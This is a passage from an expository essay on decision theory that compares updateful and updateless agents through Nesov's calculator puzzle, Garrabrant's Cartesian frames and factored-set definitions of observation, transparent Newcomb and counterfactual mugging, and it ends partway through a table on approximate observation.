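Vladimir Nesov, who introduced counterfactual mugging, also devised a puzzle in which an unreliable instrument seems to separate the two views. An agent taking a test must answer whether a number Q is even. The formula for Q is too complicated to work out by hand, and the agent considers even and odd equally likely. It types the formula into a calculator that gives the right answer 99 percent of the time and errs at random. The calculator displays "even", and the agent writes "even" on its answer sheet.

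Omega then appears and asks about the branch in which the calculator displayed "odd" for the same formula. Omega will write the answer the agent chooses now on the sheet in that branch, regardless of what the agent's counterpart there would have written. Omega makes this offer only when the display is "even". What should the agent tell Omega to write?

An agent that conditions on the display is 99 percent sure that Q is even. The value of Q is a matter of arithmetic and doesn't depend on the display, so if Q is even here, it is also even in the other branch, and the calculator there has made a mistake. The agent therefore tells Omega to write "even".

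An updateless agent compares the two policies by their prior probability of producing a correct sheet.

| | Display "even" | Display "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Q is odd | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Under either policy, the agent writes "even" when the display is "even", which contributes 0.495 to the probability of a correct answer. Having Omega write "odd" when the display is "odd" adds another 0.495, for a total of 0.99. Having Omega write "even" there adds only 0.005, for a total of 0.5. The updateless agent therefore chooses "odd".

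The conditioning agent's belief about Q is correct, but that alone doesn't make "even" the better choice. The updateful formula assigns probability zero to every world where the display shows "odd". Omega's writing affects only those worlds, so the two answers tie. To prefer "even", the agent must also care about the "odd" branch and decide how much weight to give it.

One natural choice is to weight the branch by the probability that the calculator would display "odd", which is 0.01 if Q is even and 0.99 if Q is odd. After seeing "even", the agent gives these two cases probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The advantage of writing "even" is then 0.99 × 0.01 and that of writing "odd" is 0.01 × 0.99, so the answers tie again. An updateless agent uses the prior probability of one half for both cases, so it compares 0.5 × 0.01 with 0.5 × 0.99 and chooses "odd".

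The two views conflict because the agent sees one display and chooses what happens under the other, not because the calculator is unreliable. If Omega never appears and the agent only fills in its own sheet, both procedures have it write what the calculator displays, as long as the calculator is right more than half the time. With Omega's offer in place, a more reliable calculator makes the conflict worse. If the calculator is right with probability r, the policy of having Omega write "odd" produces a correct sheet with probability r, while the policy of having it write "even" does so with probability one half. At 99.9 percent reliability, the agent that conditions is even more confident in "even", and having Omega write "even" lowers the chance of a correct sheet slightly more. The thought experiment needs some noise only so that the same formula could have produced a different display.

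## How can an observation be described as a split into subagents?

In the calculator puzzle, the two procedures disagree because the agent's answer takes effect under a display it did not see. This suggests defining observation by what an agent's choices can affect rather than by its beliefs. Scott Garrabrant worked out such a definition in 2020 as part of his theory of Cartesian frames. Roughly, an agent observes an event if it can make one choice when the event holds and another when it doesn't. Garrabrant proved that an agent can do this exactly when one can split it into subagents, one for each thing it might observe. There are two ways to make the split, one matching the updateful procedure and the other matching the updateless one.

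### Writing a situation as a table

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that returns a world for each pair of options. If the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e, the resulting world is a · e. When there are only a few options, one can write the frame as a table, with a row for each agent option and a column for each environment option.

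A traveller who can't see the weather has two options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

The first letter of each world's name stands for umbrella (u) or no umbrella (n), and the second for rain (r) or sun (s). In ur, for example, he carries an umbrella in the rain.

If he can look out of the window first, he has four options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
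| Always carry | ur | us |
| Never carry | nr | ns |
| Carry only in rain | ur | ns |
| Carry only in sun | nr | us |

The rows are his four policies. Each row in a frame is one complete way the agent could choose to behave. A frame does not represent the agent's perceptions or movements separately, so the theory derives perception from the pattern of the entries.

Game theorists use similar tables, with payoffs in place of worlds. A frame contains neither payoffs nor probabilities, because the theory is about what an agent could do, not what it should do. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) present the theory to philosophers in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, and list adding a probability measure over environments as future work. Mathematicians had already studied these tables under the name Chu spaces. Garrabrant's contribution was to interpret them as agents facing environments.

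### Observing as choosing conditionally

Let S be an event, such as rain. By Garrabrant's definition, the agent can observe S if, for any two of its options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option a that meets two conditions for every environment option e:

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e;
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

In words, the agent can always "do a₀ if S holds, and a₁ otherwise".

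The traveller at the window passes this test for rain. He has four options, so there are sixteen ordered pairs to check. "Always carry if it rains, otherwise never carry" is the third row of his table. "Carry only in sun if it rains, otherwise carry only in rain" amounts to never carrying. The result of every pair depends only on what the first option does in rain and what the second does in sun, and the table has a row for each of the four combinations.

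The traveller without a window fails the test because he has no row for "umbrella if it rains, otherwise no umbrella". He can observe only the trivial events, the one that contains every world and the one that contains none.

An agent that can observe S can also observe "not S", by swapping a₀ and a₁. If it can observe both S and T, it can observe "S or T" by applying the definition twice. It first finds an option a₂ that does a₀ if S holds and a₁ otherwise, and then an option that does a₀ if T holds and a₂ otherwise. With finitely many worlds, it follows that the observable events are exactly the unions of cells of some partition. The proof that conditioning and choosing a policy agree started from such a partition, but here the partition is derived from the table.

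An agent can observe an event in this sense without seeing or knowing anything, because the definition concerns what the agent's choices can depend on. Garrabrant adds a third column to the traveller's table, for an environment in which a meteor strikes before the traveller is born. Every row has the same entry in that column, so the traveller counts as able to observe the meteor. For a similar reason, a bystander with only one option can observe every event.

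### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

Suppose the traveller at the window gets a fifth option, seeding the clouds and carrying an umbrella. It rains whenever he takes this option, so the new row has ur in both columns. The column labelled "Sun" now stands for a day that would be sunny if he left the clouds alone.

He can no longer observe rain. Suppose his plan is "if it rains, never carry, and otherwise seed the clouds", and the day is in the sunny column. If it rains, the plan requires him to follow "never carry", but that option leaves the day sunny. If it stays sunny, the plan requires him to seed the clouds, which would make it rain. Neither outcome is consistent with the plan, so no option can carry it out, even if he is given more options.

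The same argument works for any event S. Suppose that in some column e, option a₀ leads to a world outside S and option a₁ leads to a world inside it. If the agent could observe S, it would have an option a that does a₀ if S holds and a₁ otherwise. If a · e were in S, it would equal a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e were outside S, it would equal a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so if the agent can observe S, every column lies wholly inside or wholly outside S, and nothing the agent does affects whether S holds.

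Garrabrant calls an event *controllable* if the agent has one option that guarantees it and another that guarantees its opposite, whatever the environment does. If the environment has at least one option, no event is both controllable and observable. If an agent can both observe an event and guarantee it, the event was inevitable. The row that guarantees the event has an entry inside it in every column, and because the event is observable, every column must then lie wholly inside it.

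Frames don't represent time explicitly, but these results imply a rough order of events, because an agent can observe only what doesn't depend on its choices. For example, in the frame for a whole game of chess, White cannot observe Black's first reply, since White's opening move may influence it. If the opening move is instead treated as part of the environment, and the agent chooses only White's later moves, those choices can depend on the reply, so White can observe it.

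Columns that lie wholly inside or outside an event are necessary for observing it but not sufficient. The traveller without a window has no influence over the rain and still can't observe it. Counterfactual mugging is another case in which the columns are in order and observation fails. If Omega predicts perfectly, the frame is this:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | loses $100 | gains $10,000 |
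| Refuse if asked | loses nothing | gains nothing |

The agent can't observe heads in Garrabrant's sense, even though it can't affect the coin and it learns, in the everyday sense, that the coin landed heads. Observing heads would require an option that does what "refuse" does on heads and what "pay" does on tails. With that option, the agent would keep its $100 on heads and still collect $10,000 on tails, but there is no such row.

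Whether the agent can observe heads depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Suppose they include whether the agent paid on heads but leave out what Omega does on tails. Both entries under "Tails" are then the same world, and the agent can observe heads. Garrabrant and colleagues give a general method for moving between descriptions like these. In their example, one set of worlds distinguishes only what someone eats for lunch, and a finer set also distinguishes the colour of her socks. Because an agent can observe an event under one description and not under another, the definition of exact observation describes a response that "changes nothing that matters" where the event fails. In a frame, the differences that matter are those the worlds distinguish.

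The single condition on rows covers all three assumptions behind the agreement proof. The agent can tell the cells apart because it has a row for every combination of responses. Its policy doesn't change which cell holds because each column lies within one cell. The outcome in a cell depends only on the response for that cell because the conditional option copies a₀ there, whatever a₁ is.

### Splitting the agent by assumption

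If the traveller can observe rain, one can split his table into a table for rain and a table for no rain, then combine the two to rebuild the original. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* uses this as a second definition of observability. An agent can observe S if its frame is equivalent to a combination of two frames, one containing only worlds in S and the other only worlds outside it. Garrabrant later extended the definition to any finite partition and called it *additive* after the kind of combination it uses.

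Garrabrant and colleagues treat two frames as equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and duplicate columns leaves the same table, apart from the labels. Duplicate rows can be deleted because two rows with the same entries are the same act as far as the agent is concerned.

One gets the parts by *assuming* each cell in turn. To assume rain, keep only those environment options that guarantee rain whatever the agent does, and delete the rest. In the traveller's table, only the first column survives. "Always carry" and "carry only in rain" now have the same entry, and so do the other two rows, so the table shrinks to this:

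| Assuming rain | Rain |
|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur |
| No umbrella | nr |

Assuming sun leaves the other column:

| Assuming sun | Sun |
|---|---|
| Umbrella | us |
| No umbrella | ns |

The operation that puts the parts back together is the *product*. An option in the product is a pair, with one option from each part. The columns are all the columns of the first part followed by all the columns of the second. To fill in an entry, one uses whichever member of the pair belongs to that column. For the traveller, this gives four rows:

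| Choice in rain | Choice in sun | Rain | Sun | Original option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella | ur | us | Always carry |
| No umbrella | No umbrella | nr | ns | Never carry |
| Umbrella | No umbrella | ur | ns | Carry only in rain |
| No umbrella | Umbrella | nr | us | Carry only in sun |

Garrabrant uses this same example to introduce the product. The rebuilt table matches the original, so the traveller can observe rain.

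When an agent can't observe the event, the rebuilt table differs from the original in a way that shows why. For the traveller without a window, the parts are the same as above, so the product has four rows where his own table has two. The extra rows are conditional policies that he can't carry out. For the cloud-seeding traveller, no column guarantees sun, since he could always make it rain. Assuming sun therefore deletes both columns, assuming rain deletes the second, and the sunny day is missing from the product. In counterfactual mugging, the product keeps every column but again has four rows instead of two. In one of the extra rows, the agent refuses on heads and collects on tails.

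### Splitting the agent into a team

The second way of splitting the agent keeps all the worlds in each part's table. It depends on the concept of being *powerless outside* an event. An agent is powerless outside S if, in any column where one of its options leads to a world outside S, all its options lead to that same world, so its choices can make a difference only when the world ends up in S.

By the *multiplicative* definition, an agent can observe a partition if its frame is equivalent to a team of subagents, one per cell, each powerless outside its own cell. To construct the subagents, start from the tables made by assumption. Then give each table an extra column for every world outside its cell that occurs in the original table, with that world as the entry in every row. The traveller's rainy-day subagent has this table:

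| Rainy-day subagent | Rain | Sun, partner carries | Sun, partner doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella in rain | ur | us | ns |
| No umbrella in rain | nr | us | ns |

The sunny-day subagent has the corresponding one:

| Sunny-day subagent | Sun | Rain, partner carries | Rain, partner doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella in sun | us | ur | nr |
| No umbrella in sun | ns | ur | nr |

Each subagent treats its partner's choice, like the weather, as part of the environment. The rainy-day subagent's two rows differ only in the first column, so its choice has no effect when it isn't raining.

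The *tensor* is the operation that forms a team. The team's options are pairs, as in the product, but its columns are harder to find because each must be an environment for both members at once, and each member's environment includes the other member.

A column of the team's table therefore consists of two functions. The first, h, takes each option of the sunny-day subagent to a column in the rainy-day subagent's table. The second, g, takes each option of the rainy-day subagent to a column in the sunny-day subagent's table. Whatever the two members choose, both tables must lead to the same world. If the rainy-day subagent chooses a and its partner chooses b, the requirement is

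a · h(b) = b · g(a), for every a and every b.

There are nine candidates for h, because it takes each of two options to one of three columns. There are also nine for g, which makes 81 pairs. We can find the pairs that meet the requirement by considering where h takes "umbrella in sun".

Suppose h takes one of the sunny-day subagent's options to the column "Rain". The world is then ur or nr, depending on the rainy-day subagent's choice. For the other table to give the same worlds, g must take "umbrella in rain" to "Rain, partner carries" and "no umbrella in rain" to "Rain, partner doesn't". The sunny-day subagent's choice makes no difference in those columns, so h must take its other option to "Rain" as well. This pair of functions represents a rainy day.

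Now suppose h takes "umbrella in sun" to "Sun, partner carries". The world is us whatever the rainy-day subagent does, so g must take both of that subagent's options to "Sun". If the sunny-day subagent leaves the umbrella at home instead, the world is ns, so h must take that option to "Sun, partner doesn't", and g and h together represent a sunny day.

The last possibility is that h takes "umbrella in sun" to "Sun, partner doesn't". The world would then be ns while the sunny-day subagent carries the umbrella, but its table has no ns in that row. So only two of the 81 pairs work. The team's table has two columns, one for rain and one for sun, and its four rows are the traveller's original policies.

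The tensor can have more columns than one would expect. In another of Garrabrant's examples, Jack, Kate and Luke take a majority vote on whether to have a party, and the worlds distinguish only whether the party happens. The team of Jack and Kate should face two environment options, Luke voting for and Luke voting against, but the tensor of their two tables has six columns. The extra columns include cases where Jack alone or Luke alone decides, because the tables for Jack and Kate fit those voting rules equally well. These extra columns don't arise when each subagent is powerless outside its own cell.

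### Why the definitions agree

Garrabrant's theorem is about finite partitions of a set that contains at least one world. For any agent with at least one option, the following are equivalent:

- The agent has an option for every way of choosing conditionally on the cells.
- Its frame is equivalent to the product of the frames one gets by assuming each cell.
- Its frame is equivalent to the tensor of subagents that are each powerless outside their own cell.

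The proof shows that the first condition implies the second, the second implies the third, and the third implies the first. Two cells, S and everything else, are enough, because merging cells and separating them again one at a time extends the argument to larger partitions.

If an agent can choose conditionally on S, then by the self-reference argument every column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. Assuming S keeps the first group of columns and assuming its complement keeps the second, so no column is lost. Each row of the product is a pair (a₀, a₁), which has the same entries as the agent's option "a₀ if S holds, a₁ otherwise". Conversely, each original option a has the same entries as the pair (a, a). The two tables therefore have the same rows, apart from duplicates.

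The step from the product to the tensor repeats the 81-pair calculation in general form. If a column of the team's table leads to a world in S for some choice by the two members, the second member is powerless there. When it switches options, the world stays the same, so the first member stays in the same column f of its own table. When the first member switches, the world changes just as it would in column f. The team's column is therefore an exact copy of f. The same reasoning applies outside S, so the team has one column for each column of the product. The published proof of this step had a gap, because the first member could move to a different column with the same entries. A commenter closed the gap by deleting duplicates from the parts at the start.

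Finally, suppose the agent is a team of this kind. Take any two of its options, (a₀, b₀) and (a₁, b₁), where the first member of each pair has power only in S and the second has power only outside it. The team also has the mixed option (a₀, b₁). If this leads to a world in S, the result is the same as for (a₀, b₀), because the second member has no power there. If it leads to a world outside S, the result is the same as for (a₁, b₁), because the first member has no power there. The mixed option is therefore "the first if S holds, the second otherwise", as the definition of observability requires.

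The theorem is restricted to agents with at least one option because a commenter found that it fails otherwise. Consider a frame with no agent options and no environment options, so its table is empty. The first condition holds because there are no options to combine. The second holds because assuming a cell leaves the table empty, and the product of empty tables is empty. But the tensor of two empty tables is not empty. There is exactly one pair of functions from the empty set to itself, and it trivially meets the consistency requirement, so the team's table has one column and no rows. The commenter proposed adding a clause to the multiplicative definition under which an agent with no options observes every finite partition, which changes nothing for agents that have options.

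Garrabrant gives eight definitions, most of them variants of these three. The remaining idea is to give the agent control of the event and then return it to the environment. *Internalising* the weather lets the traveller decide whether it rains as well as whether he carries the umbrella, so his table has a single column with four rows, ur, nr, us and ns. *Externalising* the weather returns that decision to the environment but lets his other choices depend on the weather in any way he likes, which produces the table with four policies. The traveller at the window started with that table, so he can observe rain, whereas the traveller without a window started with only two policies, so he can't.

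### What each part can rely on

Garrabrant calls the additive definition updateful and the multiplicative one updateless. He explains that a part made by assumption can rely on the world ending up in its cell, while a member of the team can rely on its choices affecting nothing outside its cell.

The first promise matches conditioning, since the table made by assuming rain contains no sunny worlds. The second promise matches the updateless calculation, where the rainy-day subagent still has the sunny worlds in its table and can ignore them only because its two rows have the same entries for those worlds.

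Frames contain no numbers, so the theorem doesn't cover expected utility. Suppose we add the scores and probabilities from the earlier umbrella example. Then the part that assumes rain makes the same comparison as the updateful traveller, and the rainy-day subagent makes the same comparison as the updateless traveller, so both take the umbrella.

The parts also relate differently to the whole agent. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of subagent. An *additive* subagent faces the same environment as the whole agent but has fewer options, like someone who has committed to not taking a certain road. A *multiplicative* subagent is like one player in a team, and its environment includes the other players' choices. The rainy-day subagent is multiplicative. The part made by assuming rain is the whole traveller, facing fewer things that could happen, and is neither kind of subagent,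 even though it comes from the additive definition.

When an agent can observe the event exactly, both promises hold and the two descriptions are interchangeable. Garrabrant prefers the team, partly because he expects it to work better when observation is only approximate. In counterfactual mugging, only the first promise holds. When Omega asks for the $100, the coin has landed heads, so an agent relying on the first promise is relying on something true. Its table has no column for tails, and nothing in the table shows that one is missing. The second promise fails because it requires the agent's choice to make no difference on tails, where the choice makes a difference of $10,000.

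## When may an agent ignore the worlds it does not see?

In Garrabrant's theory of frames, a team member's choices change nothing outside its own cell. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) bases a later definition of observation on the same idea. The definition has two conditions, and an agent that meets both may ignore the worlds where the event does not occur. Two well-known puzzles each violate one of the conditions, and updateful and updateless agents disagree about both puzzles.

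### Factors, histories and orthogonality

Suppose someone tosses two coins. There are four possible worlds, HH, HT, TH and TT. One partition divides them by the first coin and another by the second. Choosing one part from each partition singles out exactly one world. A set of partitions with this property is a *factorization* if each partition has at least two parts, and its partitions are its *factors*. A *finite factored set* is a finite set of worlds together with a factorization.

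A third partition divides the worlds by whether the coins match, with HH and TT in one part and HT and TH in the other. The *history* of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which part the world is in. Whether the coins match depends on both coins, so the history of this partition contains both, while the history of the first coin contains only that coin. Two partitions are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. The first coin is orthogonal to the second, but not to whether the coins match.

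Orthogonality is stricter than statistical independence. If both coins are fair, the chance of a match is one half whichever way the first coin lands, so the first coin and the match are independent. But if the second coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the chance of a match is 60 percent when the first lands heads and 40 percent when it lands tails. Garrabrant proves that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution in which the factors are independent of one another, so the first coin and the match are not orthogonal.

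The theory takes the factors as given. We could instead use the first coin and the match as factors, because together they also single out one world. The second coin would then be determined by them, and the first coin would be orthogonal to the match. What an agent can observe therefore depends on the choice of factors.

The definition of observing also needs orthogonality *within* a set of worlds. Suppose we keep only HH and TT, where the coins match. Each coin now reveals the other, so they should no longer count as orthogonal. Garrabrant therefore also requires that taking the values of the factors in the history from one world in the set, and the values of all other factors from another, always gives a world in the set. Combining the first coin of HH with the second coin of TT gives HT, which is not in the set, so within this set each coin's history contains both coins. If we instead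 keep only HH and HT, the second coin's history contains just the second coin, and the first coin's history is empty because that coin no longer varies.

### Two conditions for observing an event

In the definition, the agent is a partition A whose parts are its options. A further partition, W, captures everything the agent cares about, so the agent is indifferent between two worlds in the same part of W. The agent observes an event E with respect to W if it meets two conditions:

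- *No control:* A is orthogonal to whether E holds.
- *No outside influence:* within the worlds where E fails, A is orthogonal to W.

*Outside influence* is the effect that an agent's response to an observation has on worlds where the agent does not make that observation. The second condition allows such effects as long as they change nothing the agent cares about.

"Observes" is slightly misleading, because an agent can meet both conditions even when E is false, and even when it has no evidence about E. Garrabrant explains that the agent "can safely assume that E holds". If the assumption is true, the agent has chosen for the right worlds. If it is false, the agent loses nothing, because no other choice would have made a difference it cares about.

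The two conditions take the place of assumptions (b) and (c) in the earlier proof of agreement. The options then differ only in how well they do in worlds where E holds, so updateful and updateless agents rank them the same way whenever E has positive probability. This is true for any prior that treats the factors as independent.

### One agent that cannot see a coin and one that can

Suppose an agent will raise its left or right hand, and a coin will land heads or tails. If the agent can't see the coin, there are two factors, the hand and the coin, and four worlds. Suppose the agent cares about both factors, so W distinguishes all four worlds.

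This agent can't control the coin, because the hand and the coin are separate factors, but it doesn't observe heads. In the tails worlds, its choice still determines which hand goes up, and it cares about that. If it assumed heads and chose accordingly, it could raise the wrong hand on tails.

Now suppose the agent sees the coin before it moves. The three factors are the coin, the agent's response to heads and its response to tails, which together give eight worlds. The agent has four options, one for each pair of responses. It still cares only about how the coin lands and which hand it actually raises, so W has four parts with two worlds in each. Two tails worlds that differ only in what the agent would have done on heads are in the same part.

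The agent as a whole still doesn't observe heads, since its choice includes its response to tails, but its response to heads does observe heads when treated as a separate agent. That response can't affect how the coin lands. It also can't affect anything the agent cares about in the tails worlds, because all of that depends on the response to tails. It can therefore safely assume heads even when the coin has landed tails.

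Garrabrant uses this kind of division to define what it means for an agent to observe a partition. The agent's choice must be orthogonal to the partition, and the agent must be divisible into subagents, one for each cell, that together determine its whole choice. Each subagent must be orthogonal to W within the worlds outside its own cell.

The agent with four options passes this test if we treat its two responses as the subagents. The agent with two options fails because we can't divide a choice between two options, so at least one subagent would have to make the whole choice. That subagent would have outside influence, because its choice determines which hand goes up however the coin lands.

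### Transparent Newcomb

In 2006, Gary Drescher published a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes, including the one that is opaque in the original. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent may take both boxes or only B. Beforehand, a reliable predictor put the million in B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only B after seeing that B was full. The agent sees that B is full.

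The predictor's rule mentions only the agent's response to a full box. Demski and Garrabrant give the reason when they discuss predictors that reveal their predictions. If an agent does the opposite of whatever prediction it is shown, nobody can both predict it correctly and show it the prediction. An agent that took both boxes when B was full and only B when it was empty would falsify any prediction of its actual choice that the contents of B revealed. But the predictor can still correctly predict how that agent would respond to a full box.

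If the predictor is perfect, the four policies have these results:

| Policy | Box B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always take only B | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take only B if it is full, otherwise both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both if B is full, otherwise only B | Empty | $0 |
| Always take both | Empty | $1,000 |

The updateless agent adopts one of the first two policies and leaves the $1,000 behind. The updateful agent conditions on the box being full, so it compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking only B, and takes both (*Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most common view of what is rational, although they argue against it. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that follows this view never sees a full box.

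The agent doesn't observe that B is full, in Garrabrant's sense, because its response to a full box controls whether B is full. The other condition holds because B is empty only in worlds where the agent would have taken both boxes if it had seen B full. Its response to a full box is therefore the same in all of those worlds and can't influence anything within them.

MacDermott and colleagues use a causal graph to explain the disagreement. The agent's decision rule affects its payoff through both the agent's action and the predictor's expectation. Conditioning on the contents of the box blocks the second route, so both causal and evidential decision theory recommend taking both boxes. An updateless version of causal decision theory would take only box B, so reaching that answer does not require a new theory of causation.

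### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the updateless agent pays Omega $100 on heads because an agent that would pay receives $10,000 on tails, so the policy has a prior expected gain of $4,950. The updateful agent refuses to pay. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) has heads and tails the other way round, which makes no difference to the puzzle.

There are two factors here, the coin and the agent's response to Omega's request. The agent has no control over the coin. But within the tails worlds, its response settles whether it receives $10,000, so it has outside influence on something it cares about. The two puzzles therefore fail in opposite ways, while the traveller's choice of what to do in rain meets both conditions:

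| Event | Can the response affect whether the event holds? | Can it affect anything that matters if the event fails? |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining | No | No |
| Box B is full | Yes | No |
| The coin landed heads | No | Yes |

The answer to the last question depends on what the agent cares about. If it didn't care what happened on tails, W would not distinguish the tails worlds. The agent would then observe heads and could safely refuse to pay. A defender of conditioning might say that the agent should stop caring about tails once the coin has landed heads. Garrabrant's definition can't settle whether seeing heads should change what the agent cares about, because it takes W as fixed.

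### The case for the updateful answers

The agent in transparent Newcomb can see the million dollars. Nothing it does now will remove them, and it can take another $1,000 as well. People who predictably take only B end up richer, but one can explain this without calling their choice rational. James Joyce, for example, argued in 1999 that the predictor in the original Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. An updateful agent can agree that it should have bound itself to take only B if it could have done so before the predictor acted, and that it would be better off as a different kind of agent. Neither admission gives it a reason to leave $1,000 behind now.

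Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some problems are unfair, such as one with a predictor that rewards only agents who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, responds only to what the agent will do, not to how it decides, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. They add that an agent following evidential decision theory would pay for a blindfold in transparent Newcomb, since it takes only one box when it can't see inside. They also argue that the puzzle has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues only those who will pay afterwards and many people think one should pay.

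These replies answer the charge of unfairness better than they answer the argument about the $1,000. An updateful agent can accept that the predictor treats everyone alike and still ask what it would gain now by taking less money.

Counterfactual mugging is the strongest case for updating. An agent that leaves the $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb at least has a million dollars, whereas one that pays Omega on heads has only lost money. Nesov strengthens the case by supposing that the agent will never meet Omega again and that the coin is deterministic, so there is hardly any branch of reality in which it landed the other way and Omega paid the $10,000.

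A commenter on Nesov's post defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. Omega tells the agent that it would have handed over $10,000, but the agent would have refused to pay after losing. That agent would wish it were the kind that pays. Another commenter objects that the agent isn't in this situation, because the coin has already landed and the agent has lost.

Changing the game slightly makes that objection less convincing. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way. An updateful agent that considers only what its payment would cause always refuses, because the $10,000 depends on what it would have done after the other outcome. It gets nothing, so it can't object here that paying only helps someone in a world that never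 came about.

Another objection in the comments introduces No-mega, a being as trustworthy as Omega that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. If the prior probabilities of meeting Omega and No-mega are p and q, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × p and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × q. Refusing is better if No-mega is more than about half as likely as Omega. An updateless agent that has met Omega can't dismiss No-mega for that reason, because that would be conditioning.

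One reply is that a third being, which rewards those who would pay, is about as likely as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel. That may be a reasonable prior, but the puzzle doesn't specify it. The updateless recommendation to pay therefore rests on an assumption about beings the agent hasn't met. The updateful agent needs no such assumption, which is an advantage because it has less to get right. But this doesn't show that conditioning leads to better results as judged by the prior.

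### What the definition adds to Cartesian frames

According to Garrabrant, a factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame, except that it doesn't record which factor is the agent and which is the environment. In a factored set with three factors, a multiplicative subagent corresponds to one factor, and the whole agent corresponds to that factor together with one of the others.

For observation, the main difference between frames and factored sets is the partition W. In a frame, the same set of worlds has to both describe the situation and mark what matters, so choosing coarser or finer worlds changes what an agent can observe. In a factored set, the worlds can include what the agent would have done on heads when the coin landed tails, and W leaves out whatever the agent doesn't care about. If W distinguished all eight worlds in the example of the agent that sees the coin,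 the agent's response to heads would count as an effect within the tails worlds, and the agent could not observe the coin. An agent that had at least two options and cared about every difference between worlds could observe only the event that contains every world.

Histories also order events. One partition comes before another if its history is part of the other's, so the first coin comes before the match. Garrabrant considers this a meaningful account of time and thinks frames mostly fail to provide one.

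He also suggests treating orthogonality as an assumption an agent makes in order to decide, and not only as a fact about the world. An agent that sees a coin landed heads might assume that its decision has no effect on the tails worlds, even if this is only approximately true. The definition itself requires it to be exactly true. If Omega paid one cent on tails instead of $10,000, an agent that cared about the cent would still fail the condition.

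## Which view holds up better when observation is only approximate?

When Omega pays only one cent on tails, the agent doesn't strictly observe heads, but updateful and updateless agents both keep their $100. Cases like this are approximate in the sense that the agent knows what it has seen, but its response has a small effect on whether the event holds or on what happens if it doesn't.

In his work on Cartesian frames, Garrabrant proves that his updateful and updateless definitions of observability are equivalent. He then says that the two views diverge as soon as one tries to approximate observation. He argues that the updateless view approximates better because it makes sense to think of a subagent whose choices have only a very small effect on worlds where it doesn't make its observation.

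This is an informal argument of a few sentences, and no theorem supports it. Since frames contain no numbers, the theory has no way to measure how small an effect is. He later suggests that an agent looking at heads might assume its choice has no effect on the tails worlds, but that still leaves no way to measure how much worse the agent does if the assumption is slightly false.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, come closer to an answer. They divide the expected utility of an updateless agent into branches, one for each observation. They say the agent behaves updatefully in a branch if its choice there has a negligible impact on the expected utility of the other branches and on the probabilities of all the branches. These are the two conditions for observing an event, except that the impact only has to be negligible, not zero. They don't say how small an impact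 has to be to count as negligible, but one can work it out.

### The size of the error

The calculation that follows comes from none of these authors, though it needs only algebra. Suppose an agent is choosing its response to an event E and the rest of its policy is fixed. Let p be the probability of E, u the expected utility if E holds, and v the expected utility if it doesn't. All three may depend on the response. The prior value of a response is

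V = p · u + (1 − p) · v.

Now compare two responses. Write Δ for the value under the first minus the value under the second, and a bar for the mean of the two. The difference between two products splits into two parts:

Δ(p · u) = p̄ · Δu + ū · Δp.

Splitting (1 − p) · v in the same way and adding the results gives

ΔV = p̄ · Δu + (ū − v̄) · Δp + (1 − p̄) · Δv.

This sum is exact, however large the changes are. The updateless agent chooses the first response if the whole sum is positive. The updateful agent has conditioned on E, so it chooses the first response if Δu is positive and ignores the other two terms.

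Those two terms correspond to the two conditions for observing an event. If the agent has no control over E, Δp is zero and the second term vanishes. If the agent has no outside influence, Δv is zero and the third term vanishes. When both vanish, only p̄ · Δu remains, which has the same sign as Δu.

The formula also covers cases where the conditions fail slightly. The two agents disagree only if the omitted terms together have the opposite sign from p̄ · Δu and are larger in magnitude. When Omega's reward is one cent, paying Omega changes u by −$100 and v by one cent. Both changes have weight one half, so the average loss is $50 and the average gain is half a cent. The omitted gain is 10,000 times smaller than the loss, so both agents refuse to pay.

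### How accurate does the predictor have to be?

In the original puzzles, the predictor is perfect or close to it, so the omitted terms are very large. They shrink as the predictor becomes less accurate. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability q, whichever response the agent would give.

With the payoffs in *Counterfactual Mugging*, an agent that would pay receives $10,000 on tails with probability q. One that would refuse receives it with probability 1 − q, when Omega gets the prediction wrong. Being willing to pay therefore changes v by $10,000 × (2q − 1). The coin is fair and the agent can't affect it, so

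ΔV = −$50 + $5,000 × (2q − 1).

This is positive if q is above 0.505.

In transparent Newcomb, the event is that box B is full, and q is the probability that the predictor is right about what the agent would do on seeing it full. An agent that would take only B finds it full with probability q, and one that would take both finds it full with probability 1 − q. Suppose the agent takes both boxes whenever B is empty, so v is $1,000 for either response. Taking only B lowers u by $1,000 and raises p by 2q − 1. The mean of p is one half, and ū − v̄ is $999,500, so

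ΔV = −$500 + $999,500 × (2q − 1).

Taking only B is better if q is above about 0.50025. If the agent would instead take only the empty box, the threshold is the same to five decimal places.

Here are the terms for a predictor that is right 51 percent of the time:

| Comparison | Term that conditioning keeps | Effect on the event's probability | Effect outside the event | Total |
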